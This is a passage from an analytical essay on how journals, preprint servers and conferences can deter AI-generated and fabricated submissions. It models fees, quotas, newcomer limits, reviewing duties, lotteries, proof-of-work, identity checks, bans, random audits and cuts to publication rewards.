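where *z* is the share of potential demand for reviews that the journal can meet and *h* is the share of the gain that waiting uses up. A journal that can meet 40% of demand and whose delay uses up 25% of the gain needs a fee of 35% of it. If delay used up 60%, the journal would need no fee at all. A free journal can therefore be badly overloaded.

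*Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing* (Cotton, 2013) models an editor who sets both fees and delays. According to Lawford's summary, combining moderate fees with moderate delays screened papers best. A likely reason is that fees hurt authors short of money and delays hurt those short of time, so moderate levels of both exclude fewer good papers than a high level of either.

Cheap generation weakens the case for delay as a deterrent. A three-month wait is a serious burden for a student with one paper, but not for someone who can send 20 generated manuscripts to 20 journals at once. *One Prompt, One Paper* (Lopez-Lira and Seyfi, 2026) examines how a journal should set its fee and its review capacity as AI increases submissions. The two choices belong together because fees, unlike delays, can pay for reviewing.

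### Quotas

A quota limits how many submissions each person can make, so each one uses up a chance to send something else. Lawford and Arbuzov and colleagues describe many of the limits gatekeepers have recently introduced.

| Gatekeeper | Limit | In force |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Six applications a year per principal investigator | September 2025 |
| arXiv | Two submissions a month per submitter, three active at once | October 2026 |
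| ACL Rolling Review (computational linguistics) | 20 per author, five as first author | October 2026 |
| *The Accounting Review* | Eight first-round submissions per author in 24 months | 2026 |
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* | Three a year per listed author, with at most two desk rejections | January 2027 |
| ICLR | 20 per author, plus a rule for new authors | 2027 conference |
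| CVPR (computer vision) | 25 per author | 2027 conference |

Lawford compares a quota with a fee that would bring in the same number of papers. Each author in the model has *M* manuscripts, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and knows which are better. Under a quota of *K*, everyone sends their best *K*, and the average value of a submitted paper is

1 − (*K* + 1) / (2(*M* + 1))

If authors have ten manuscripts each and a quota of two, the average is 0.86, compared with 0.5 if they send everything. With 20 manuscripts each, it rises to 0.93. Under a quota, extra manuscripts give authors more to choose from but don't lengthen the queue.

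If every author minds paying equally, the fee does slightly better, at 0.90. An author with four excellent papers can send all four, and an author with none can send none. But $143 from a research grant is easier to part with than $143 from a stipend. When authors differ in this way, a fee lets those who hardly notice it send their weaker papers and stops others from sending good ones. In the simplest version of the model, where all authors are equally good and nobody is priced out completely, the quota wins if the variation in sensitivity to fees (its standard deviation divided by its mean) is at least

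√(*K* / ((*M* − *K*)(*M* + 1)))

In the example this is 0.15, so a fairly small difference between authors is enough. The fee works better if the people it deters tend to have worse papers, and less well if they tend to have better ones.

A fee can also shut some authors out completely. Suppose half of the authors are twice as sensitive to fees as the other half. Once each author has eight manuscripts, a fee high enough to hold submissions to an average of two per author stops the more sensitive half from submitting anything. This result depends on Lawford's assumption that no manuscript is worth more than a fixed maximum. Without it, those authors would submit only exceptional papers.

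Quotas rely only on authors' ability to rank their own work. At one large computer science conference, authors' median estimate of their chance of acceptance was 70%, but only about 25% of papers got in. At the machine learning conference ICML, however, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. People seem to be reasonably good at ranking their own work even though they are poor at estimating how good it is.

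That ability also helps fabricators. If a fabricator has 20 manuscripts, two with a 50% chance of acceptance and 18 with none, submitting all of them produces one acceptance on average. A fabricator who is limited to two submissions but can tell which manuscripts are convincing still averages one acceptance. The gatekeeper has 18 fewer manuscripts to read but publishes as much fraud as before. A fabricator who chose two at random would average 0.1 acceptances. AI reviewers, which anyone can run before submitting, presumably make the convincing manuscripts easier to identify.

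NIH introduced its cap after some investigators submitted very large numbers of applications, including one who sent more than 40 in a single round. A per-person limit works well for funders because grant winners must be real people at real institutions. But like any quota, it can't prevent a surge caused by more people each applying once.

### arXiv's first month

arXiv counts submissions across all subjects and includes rejected ones, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on the social network Mastodon. Counting rejections matters. A weak paper uses up a slot whether or not it gets through, so sending one carries a price even though arXiv charges nothing. According to Boboris, who announced the rule for arXiv, it is a stopgap while the server improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

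However, the rule counts each paper only against the person who submits it, not against the co-authors. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns to submit. Five co-authors can submit ten papers a month this way.

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026, the first month of the limit, about 4% more than in September. The recent growth of 40% a year works out at nearly 3% a month, so the total gives no sign of a slowdown. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If so, either those authors account for few of the papers, or they found other people to submit for them, or everyone else sent more.

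The first explanation is plausible. Moderators already had discretion to limit heavy submitters, so the new rule may have changed little for the most extreme cases. The limit is also loose. One person can still submit 24 papers a year, and about 21,000 people could have sent the whole October total without breaking it. The cap could still have helped moderators if the papers it blocked were the slowest to deal with. arXiv could check this by comparing the number of support tickets and the time papers spend on hold before and after October.

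Quotas can also turn away productive honest researchers. Some prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there were explanations for their output.

### Limits on newcomers

ICLR's 2027 rules limit each author to 20 papers. This affects almost nobody, since fewer than 0.2% of its authors exceeded that number in the previous cycle. A second rule allows authors who have never published at a major venue to submit only one paper without a co-author qualified to review for the conference. ICLR's reason is that qualified reviewers are scarce.

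Arbuzov and colleagues simulated this rule along with two stricter ones. Their model has 30,000 authors who write about 20,000 papers per conference. Three reviewers score each paper, with errors matched to those in the NeurIPS experiments, and the conference accepts 24.5% of the papers written. A lead author's ability correlates at 0.5 with the paper's quality. The author pool grows by 40% per conference, and newcomers are as able as existing authors. The results are for the third conference under each rule.

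| Rule | Papers blocked | Reviewing hours saved | Best 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 91% | |
| ICLR's new-author rule | 3.6% | About 4% | 89% | 76% |
| At least one author with a past acceptance | 10% | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 24% | 24% | 89% | 29% |

The newest authors make up about 29% of the pool, so ICLR's rule falls on them far more than on others. It doesn't improve selection either, because reviews are so noisy that authors with a past acceptance are only about a tenth of a standard deviation more able than those without one. The limit of two papers saves much more work, but it keeps about 6% of the best papers from reaching a reviewer, and its benefit depends on the assumption that authors judge their own papers better than reviewers do.

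The conclusion that new-author rules are nearly useless depends on newcomers being as good as everyone else. The model contains no fabricated papers or other low-effort work. If new accounts send most of that work, as they did to curl, a rule against newcomers would help more than the simulation suggests. ICLR must know how its newcomers' papers have fared in review, and could publish a comparison with other authors' papers.

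Arbuzov and colleagues would leave submission open and change how the conference judges papers:

1. An AI check turns back the weakest fifth of papers, judging only clarity and basic soundness.
2. Each remaining paper is reduced to a short summary in a fixed format, which an AI drafts and the authors approve. Every submission names one of its authors as a reader, and readers sort the summaries in sets of ten. Twenty readers see each summary.
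3. The top 30% of submissions get three full reviews, which check whether the paper delivers what the summary claims.

In the simulation this takes 3.4 expert hours per submission instead of 6. A paper that ranks between the top 3% and the top 10% gets in 95.5% of the time, compared with 74% under the present system. But nobody has measured how well researchers can rank papers from summaries. The simulation assumes that one summary judgement is as accurate as one full review today, that authors chosen as readers are as good as current reviewers, and that the AI check is as good as one reviewer. The advantage remains even with large errors in these assumptions. If the error variance of the summary judgements is three times what the simulation assumes, the same papers still get in 86% of the time.

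Fraud is a harder test of the proposal because the model leaves out people who game the system. A fabricated paper can have an excellent summary, so fakes with exciting invented results would tend to reach the last stage. There, three reviewers would read the full paper, each with fewer papers to review than today. Whether they would catch more fraud depends on whether they ask for the underlying data, which the proposal doesn't require.

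### Paying in work

Requiring authors to review works like a fee, but takes their time instead of money. Under the staged design, a submission takes its reader 3.4 hours on average, worth about $156 at the $46 an hour used earlier, which is close to the median economics fee. A student who can't afford a fee can still review. Unlike a fee, the requirement also directly adds reviewing capacity as submissions grow.

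Astronomers have for years had applicants review one another's proposals. Applicants for telescope time under the Gemini observatory's Fast Turnaround programme had to review up to about ten rival proposals, and were disqualified if their reviews were late. At the ALMA observatory, applicants have ranked more than 8,000 of one another's proposals, and their rankings varied about as much as expert panel members' scores before discussion. ICLR and ACL count only authors with a qualifying record as reviewers, so some submissions add no reviewer.

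Required reviewing takes less effort when a language model can write the review. About a fifth of ICLR's 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated, and a person who generates a paper in an afternoon is unlikely to spend 3.4 hours reading other people's. The requirement therefore makes submitting as much work as it used to be only where the gatekeeper can tell whether a person did the reading. Asking reviewers to sort summaries makes this a little easier to check, because the organisers can see how far each reader agrees with the others, but a model that ranks sensibly would pass that test too.

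The rule also gives dishonest submitters a say over other people's papers. If one submission in ten is fabricated and each submission supplies one reader, one reader in ten is a fabricator. With three readers assigned at random, 27% of papers would get at least one fabricator, and about 3% would get two or more. Random assignment is essential, because without it a paper mill's clients could review one another's papers, the arrangement that Richardson and colleagues suspect at *PLOS ONE*.

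### Paying in luck

*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) proposes, mainly as a thought experiment, letting authors volunteer for a lottery that rejects some papers at random before review. With fewer papers to review, reviewers make fewer mistakes. In equilibrium, authors with weaker papers volunteer because they have less to lose, provided they care enough about the quality of what their field publishes.

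Tang and colleagues assume in their main results that reviewers' errors fall very steeply as their workload falls. With the parameter value they use, reviewing 10% fewer papers cuts errors by 57%. The NeurIPS experiments described earlier don't support this assumption, since they showed no rise in disagreement as the conference grew, but they don't refute it either.

A fabricator has no reason to volunteer for the lottery, and making it compulsory wouldn't deter one either. A 10% lottery lowers the chance of acceptance from 5% to 4.5%, which a fabricator can offset by sending about 11% more papers at $15 each.

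### Paying in computation

Email systems faced the same problem decades ago. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) suggested that a sender's computer should solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message. The recipient's computer could check the solution almost instantly. Somebody sending a few emails would hardly notice the extra work, but a spammer sending millions would need a great deal of computing power. This approach is called proof-of-work.

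In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton estimated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard to hold back spammers who solve puzzles on hijacked computers. The two estimates were similar. Records from a large internet provider showed that puzzles this hard would also keep many legitimate senders from sending as much email as they already did, so no level of difficulty would have stopped only the spammers.

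A proof-of-work puzzle would burden honest users less at journals than in email, since an honest author sends a few papers a year and could leave a computer running overnight for each. But a fabricator who hopes to gain $2,000 at a 5% chance of acceptance would pay up to $100 per attempt, so the puzzle would have to use nearly $100 of computing to deter them. Honest authors would bear the same cost, and nobody would receive the money. A submission fee of the same size deters equally well and pays for reviews. Proof-of-work makes more sense for gatekeepers that can't easily take payments, such as a bug bounty with reporters in many countries, although attackers using hijacked computers would defeat it there as well.

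### Proof of identity

Quotas, bans and fees with waivers all depend on knowing who is submitting. Someone with ten names gets ten quotas. Using the earlier figures, an attempt that costs $15 and has a 5% chance of earning $2,000 makes $85 on average, so under a limit of two submissions a month, a second name is worth up to $170 a month to a fabricator.

arXiv tightened its check on newcomers in January 2026. According to Gault, an academic email address alone used to be enough for a new author, and the server now requires an endorsement from somebody who has already published there. The rule puts an obstacle in front of people who invent an affiliation. It also excludes some honest people, such as independent researchers or those at universities where nobody uses arXiv, unless a stranger agrees to vouch for them. An academic with a few colleagues on arXiv will barely notice it.

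Submissions kept rising after January, so the endorsement rule can't have stopped most of the growth. It checks new accounts and does nothing to limit established authors who write more.

Fourie offers some evidence that restricting submissions by affiliation can work. In the year to June 2026, the number of economics papers on arXiv grew by about 32%, while the working paper series of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), open only to affiliated economists, stayed roughly flat. The comparison is suggestive at best, because NBER's affiliates are a small, selected group, and a series that admits a limited number of people would grow slowly in any case. NBER's restriction also excludes most economists.

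Publishers can ask authors to log in through their university, link an ORCID account or, if neither is possible, show an official document. These checks would stop submitters with false affiliations, like those who submitted to *Bioethics*, and make a ban harder to evade than it was at curl.

These measures do much less against paper mills, because a mill's customers have genuine university logins and passports and will use them willingly. A mill doesn't have to pay to borrow names, as a lone fabricator would, because its customers pay to publish under their own. Each customer also has their own submission quota, so a mill with 1,000 customers could submit 2,000 papers a month to a server with arXiv's limit. Endorsements can also be bought, and someone who sells one risks little unless the gatekeeper holds endorsers responsible for the submissions that follow.

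The customer's weak point is not knowing the paper. Before accepting a paper, a journal could call each author and spend ten minutes asking what they did and why. Calling five authors would take under an hour, compared with the eight hours that two reviewers have already spent. Some buyers would still get through by preparing with a chatbot. The questions would have to stick to each person's own contribution, because some honest co-authors, who ran one test or supplied one sample, would struggle to explain the rest of the paper.

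## Punishing fraud and reducing its reward

When a phone call exposes a bought paper, the editor usually rejects it and the buyer can try another journal. Fabrication would become less attractive if the expected penalty *qF* rose or the value of acceptance *V* fell. Gatekeepers can influence the expected penalty, but employers and governments mostly control the value of acceptance.

### arXiv's one-year ban

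In May 2026 arXiv said it would ban authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. Examples include references to works that don't exist and leftover model-written instructions to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will post them, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). But Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requirement applies in some cases, depending on the offence, and typically ends after three accepted papers.

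arXiv holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. If somebody added a name without permission, arXiv generally refers the matter to the institutions involved. Software looks for suspect papers and readers can report others, so a ban can come much sooner than a retraction.

The main objection is that arXiv can't apply the rule to everyone who breaks it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references and treated the rise in untraceable ones since 2022 as caused by language models. It estimates that 78.8% of the non-existent citations sent to arXiv passed moderation. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references were untraceable rose by about 3.6 percentage points. If 3.6% of the 42,152 submissions in October 2026 broke the rule, about 1,500 papers a month would expose their authors to a ban. At one hour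 per case, including appeals, handling them would take about nine full-time staff.

arXiv doesn't have that capacity to spare. Its volunteer moderators, nearly 300 of them, handle about 1,000 papers a day, and almost 4,000 papers were waiting in October, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026). Richardson told Times Higher Education that selective enforcement would save work, but would leave authors little reason to change if the risk of punishment stayed low.

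Selective enforcement would work better if a few people were responsible for most of the trouble. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, told Nature that he has informal evidence of this for AI slop. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references, by contrast, are spread thinly over many papers. Both could be right, since sending dozens of empty manuscripts is different from failing to check two citations. Banning people who send dozens of empty manuscripts removes many submissions even if it deters nobody else.

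arXiv's ban will probably do little against deliberate fabrication, because a fabricator can run a reference checker before submitting, but it may make careless authors check their references. The rate of invented references was already changing quickly, so a fair test would compare arXiv's rate with the rate on servers without a ban. An audit of biomedical papers, reported by The Next Web, found that one in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

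### Retraction and de-indexing

Retraction punishes a paper's authors, but slowly. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found a median delay of 18 months between publication and retraction, with no significant change since 2000. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* found a delay of about 2.2 years for papers on brain and spinal tumours, and slightly longer for those retracted for misconduct. Both figures cover only retracted papers.

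*Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* gives a better idea of the odds because it followed 891 papers that had drawn complaints. By April 2024 editors had reached a decision on 263 (29%) and retracted 152 (17%). The median time to a decision was 38 months.

A delayed penalty matters less to an author who needs a promotion now. Suppose a retraction costs the author $5,000 three years later, and the author values money 20% less for each year of waiting. The penalty is then worth about $2,560 today. If journals retract 28.7% of fakes, the share that Richardson and colleagues found for suspected mill papers, the expected penalty is about $730, well below the $2,000 used earlier as the value of an acceptance. The author may also keep the promotion.

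De-indexing, or removal from a database such as Scopus, punishes the journal and everyone who publishes there, including honest authors. About 100 journals are de-indexed each year, according to a comment on PeerJ. The databases do seem to drop some of the right journals. Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, had dropped five of the 15 journals with the most retractions in *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*. But paper mills move to other journals, and a customer whose university has already counted the paper may lose nothing.

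### Employers, governments and courts

Employers can impose much larger penalties than journals can. Grove (2026), in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, describes several recent measures:

- Vietnam's science ministry has told research organisations to adopt misconduct rules and recommends reclaiming grants and banning offenders from future projects.
- India's main research funder will require applicants to declare retractions from the past five years and the reasons for them.
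- India's national university ranking will mark down institutions with many retractions.
- Several Chinese universities have dismissed senior scientists after a blogger's allegations.

Sholto David, who investigates suspect papers, warns in Grove's article that the ranking penalty may discourage universities from retracting their own bad research. Universities often hold records that a journal needs to prove fraud, so *q* falls if they are reluctant to cooperate. If a penalty doubles *F* but makes universities cooperate in only a third as many cases, the expected penalty falls by a third.

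Universities already have reason to overlook fraud. Achal Agrawal, founder of the watchdog India Research Watch, says in *The quiet crisis in academic publishing* (Murray, 2026) that most universities profit from publishing more, and that when they do investigate, junior researchers usually take the blame. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025), a study of suspect RNA research, recommends against severe penalties for people who disclose flawed work. That would make such work more likely to be discovered, but the protection would have to exclude people who confess only after an investigation starts.

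Courts have played a smaller part. *Integrity and trust in anesthesiology research* calls for criminal charges and the loss of medical licences. In one civil case, a Harvard cancer research institute agreed to a $15 million settlement after David identified altered images in its papers, and he received part of the money. Rewards like this pay outsiders to look for fraud, and in Lacetera and Zirulia's model this reduces fraud more than a harsher penalty does.

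Legal action against a mill would reach the seller as well as the customers. In 2019, a US court ordered OMICS, a publisher accused of deceiving authors about its peer review and fees, to pay $50.1 million, but OMICS ran journals and was not a paper mill in the sense used here. A mill can operate in one country, recruit customers in a second and publish in a third, so it is often unclear which country should prosecute. The businesses that Richardson and colleagues tracked advertised openly from 2020 to 2026, which suggests they weren't very worried about legal action.

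### Few audits with heavy consequences

If checking every paper takes too much work, a gatekeeper can check a few at random and punish fraud severely. You et al. propose that venues rerun the code, check the baselines or validate a theorem for a random subset of accepted papers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes a similar proposal, in which funders also audit projects and publish the overall results.

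A fabricator can't avoid a random audit by learning which features raise suspicion. Audits after acceptance can also catch papers that a corrupt editor let through, as long as that editor doesn't conduct them.

*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) sets out the deterrence condition for an author who has manipulated the data and code behind an accepted paper. The same reasoning extends to fabricated submissions. Let *a* be the chance that an audit exposes an accepted fake, which costs the author both the reward and a penalty *F*. With *p* for the chance of acceptance and *c* for the price of an attempt, the fabricator breaks even when

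*p*[(1 − *a*)*V* − *aF*] = *c*

The penalty needed to deter is therefore

*F* = [(1 − *a*)*V* − *c*/*p*] / *a*

The lone fabricator from earlier gains *V* = $2,000 from each accepted paper, has a *p* = 5% chance of acceptance per attempt, and spends *c* = $15 on each attempt. Each acceptance takes 20 attempts on average, which cost $300. If a journal audits 2% of accepted papers and the audits never miss a fake, the fabricator keeps an average of $1,960 of the $2,000, or $1,660 after subtracting the $300. The penalty for being caught would have to be $83,000 ($1,660 / 0.02) to cancel that expected profit.

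| Accepted papers audited | Penalty needed if audits catch every fake | Penalty needed if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $83,000 | $168,000 |
| 10% | $15,000 | $32,000 |
| 25% | $4,800 | $11,600 |
| 50% | $1,400 | $4,800 |

A $143 submission fee would deter this fabricator without the penalty. The fee would do little against a paper mill with a cooperative editor, so audits matter most for those mills.

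You and colleagues suggest publishing audit results as additions to the paper, so that the process stays corrective rather than punitive. That would make audits easier for authors to accept, but it also makes *F* small. If fabricators who are caught lose only the reward, a 2% audit rate lowers their average reward by only $40 per acceptance. A published failure would also do some damage to an author's reputation, so the real effect would be larger for authors who have one.

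An auditor can deter more fraud with the same number of checks by choosing targets well. In the audit game of Blocki and colleagues, where the offender knows the inspection rates, the auditor does best to inspect attractive targets more often, so that every inspected target offers the offender the same return.

Suppose a publisher has two journals of equal size. Acceptance is worth $2,000 to a fabricator at the first and $1,000 at the second, and the penalty for being caught is $8,000. If the publisher audits 10% of papers at each journal, the fabricator gains an average of $1,000 per accepted fake at the first and $100 at the second, and so chooses the first. If the publisher instead audits about 14.7% at the first and 5.3% at the second, the average gain is about $526 at both. The total number of audits is the same, but the fabricator's best available return falls by almost half.

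### Limits on the penalty

In Blocki and colleagues' game, too, punishment harms the auditor. The harm rises with the announced severity, even if nobody offends, because harsh rules create a fearful environment. The best policy may therefore use more inspections and a lighter penalty. Research gatekeepers face three further limits.

Most people can't pay $83,000, and a journal has no power to fine them. It can ban a submitter, retract the paper and inform the submitter's employer. Dismissal could be a large enough penalty for an established academic, since losing a job that pays $10,000 a year more than the alternative costs $100,000 over ten years. A doctor who needs one paper for a promotion and never plans to write another hardly cares about a ban. If the most a submitter can lose is $5,000, the journal has to audit about 24% of its papers. At 1,000 accepted papers a year and $2,000 per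 audit, the audits would cost about $490,000 a year, compared with $40,000 for auditing 2%.

Throwaway identities reduce the penalty to almost nothing. With *F* at zero, deterring the fabricator in the example would require audits that expose 85% of accepted fakes. Random audits therefore cannot work without identity checks. Paper mills' customers use their real names, so they have something to lose, but a mill can find new customers.

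Wrongful findings are the third limit. Suppose 5% of accepted papers are fabricated, and an audit catches 80% of them but wrongly condemns 2% of honest papers. In 200 audits, the journal would examine about 10 fakes and 190 honest papers, and condemn 8 fakes and about 4 honest papers. About a third of the penalties would fall on innocent authors. To cut that share to about 2%, the auditors could condemn no more than one honest paper in 1,000.

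Gatekeepers that punish harshly therefore need strong proof, which lets more offenders escape. arXiv, for example, requires "incontrovertible evidence", which covers only very obvious traces. Even so, the economist Jim Miller says in Grove's article that an invented reference shouldn't bring "the death penalty", and compares it to driving 3 mph over the limit. David Sanders, a biologist who works on research integrity, replies that authors who don't check references can't be trusted to scrutinise their data. Invented references are a reasonable basis for an audit, but they are only weak evidence that the data are false.

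A published audit can also teach fraudsters which mistakes to avoid. *Data-NoMAD* (2025) describes how researchers exposed fabricated data in a 2014 political science study by showing that its survey answers lacked the usual clusters at 0, 50 and 100, and that its starting values almost exactly matched an older survey's. It also notes that someone willing to commit fraud for career reasons might make false accusations for the same reasons.

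### Paying for papers

Paper mills have customers because employers reward publications. If a hospital raises a doctor's salary by $1,000 a year after one first-author paper, a doctor who buys a first authorship at the median advertised price of $788 recovers the money in under ten months. The hospital may not care whether the doctor has any talent for research.

Universities have their own reasons to reward volume. According to Agrawal in Murray's article, rankings affect how many students a university attracts and how much it can charge them. In small fields, a few papers can change a ranking. *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics* (2025) points out that mathematicians publish and cite relatively little, so a handful of manipulative practices can strongly distort metrics and careers.

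Two reforms would lower *V* for different people. If promotion committees consider only a candidate's best three papers, a fourth is worth little, which discourages bulk submissions. Someone who needs just one paper would still buy it, so lowering *V* for that person requires the employer to drop the publication requirement. This makes sense for doctors whose work is treating patients.

Both reforms take effort. If three committee members each assess three papers from each of 50 candidates, at two hours a paper, they need 900 hours in total. Counting papers takes minutes and lets the employer rely on journals' judgement instead of its own. A 2025 declaration from scientists and editors at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences nevertheless urged universities to stop rewarding volume, and called for sanctions on institutions that push for output or overlook misconduct.

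### China's limits on bonuses

China has attempted the largest reform. Some of its universities used to pay tens of thousands of dollars for a paper in a leading journal. In February 2020 the education and science ministries told institutions to stop tying bonuses directly to indexed papers and to rely less on publication counts in hiring and promotion.

The evidence doesn't show a clear fall in misconduct. The share of cancer papers worldwide that the *BMJ* classifier flagged kept rising until 2022, and a large part of the flagged papers came from China. In *Retractions in Rheumatology*, 92 of the 105 articles retracted in 2023 came from China, and Hindawi had published 74 of the 105. The median retraction in 2020–2023 came 17 months after publication, so many of these papers probably appeared after the ministries acted. In 2026 India Research Watch still listed China among the countries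 where it saw the most organised misconduct, though with more than 3,000 universities, China would have a high total at any given rate.

This evidence doesn't prove that the limits failed. Work on papers published in 2021 or 2022 often began before the limits took effect, and hospitals may have kept their promotion rules after the cash bonuses ended. The small fall in flagged papers after 2022 could be a delayed effect, though publishers' screening or a switch to AI-written papers could also explain it. A better test would compare institutions that paid large bonuses before 2020 with similar ones that paid none. If money drove the fraud, the number of suspect papers should have fallen faster at the institutions that paid bonuses.

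### Penalties and rewards together

Penalties work only if somebody detects the fraud, proves it and identifies the offender. Cutting rewards requires none of these steps, so it also deters people who use throwaway identities or submit fakes that no audit would catch. It reduces marginal submissions too, which penalties can't do.

Reducing the value of a published paper would deter paper mill customers more than lone fabricators. Customers stop buying once a paper is worth less than the mill charges, so cutting its value from $2,000 to $500 would make a $788 first authorship a bad purchase for most people. A lone fabricator who spends $15 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time spends about $300 per acceptance, and so still makes money at $500. Offsetting the drop in the cost of an attempt from $1,000 to $15 would require cutting the value of acceptance from $2,000 to $30. No plausible reform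 would go that far, because honest research also needs a reward.

Even a modest cut in the value of acceptance makes penalties easier to use. With perfect audits of 2% of accepted papers, the penalty needed to deter fabrication is $83,000 when acceptance is worth $2,000, $34,000 when it is worth $1,000, and $9,500 when it is worth $500. Below about $306, the fabricator loses money even without a penalty.

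No single gatekeeper sets the reward for fraud. A journal can't change what a hospital pays its doctors, and a university that stops counting papers may fall in the rankings while its rivals keep counting. National governments and large funders can change the rules for many employers at once. In Grove's article, Agrawal, who campaigned for India's retraction declarations, calls punishment a short-term, unsustainable solution but considers it necessary until institutions stop rewarding quantity.
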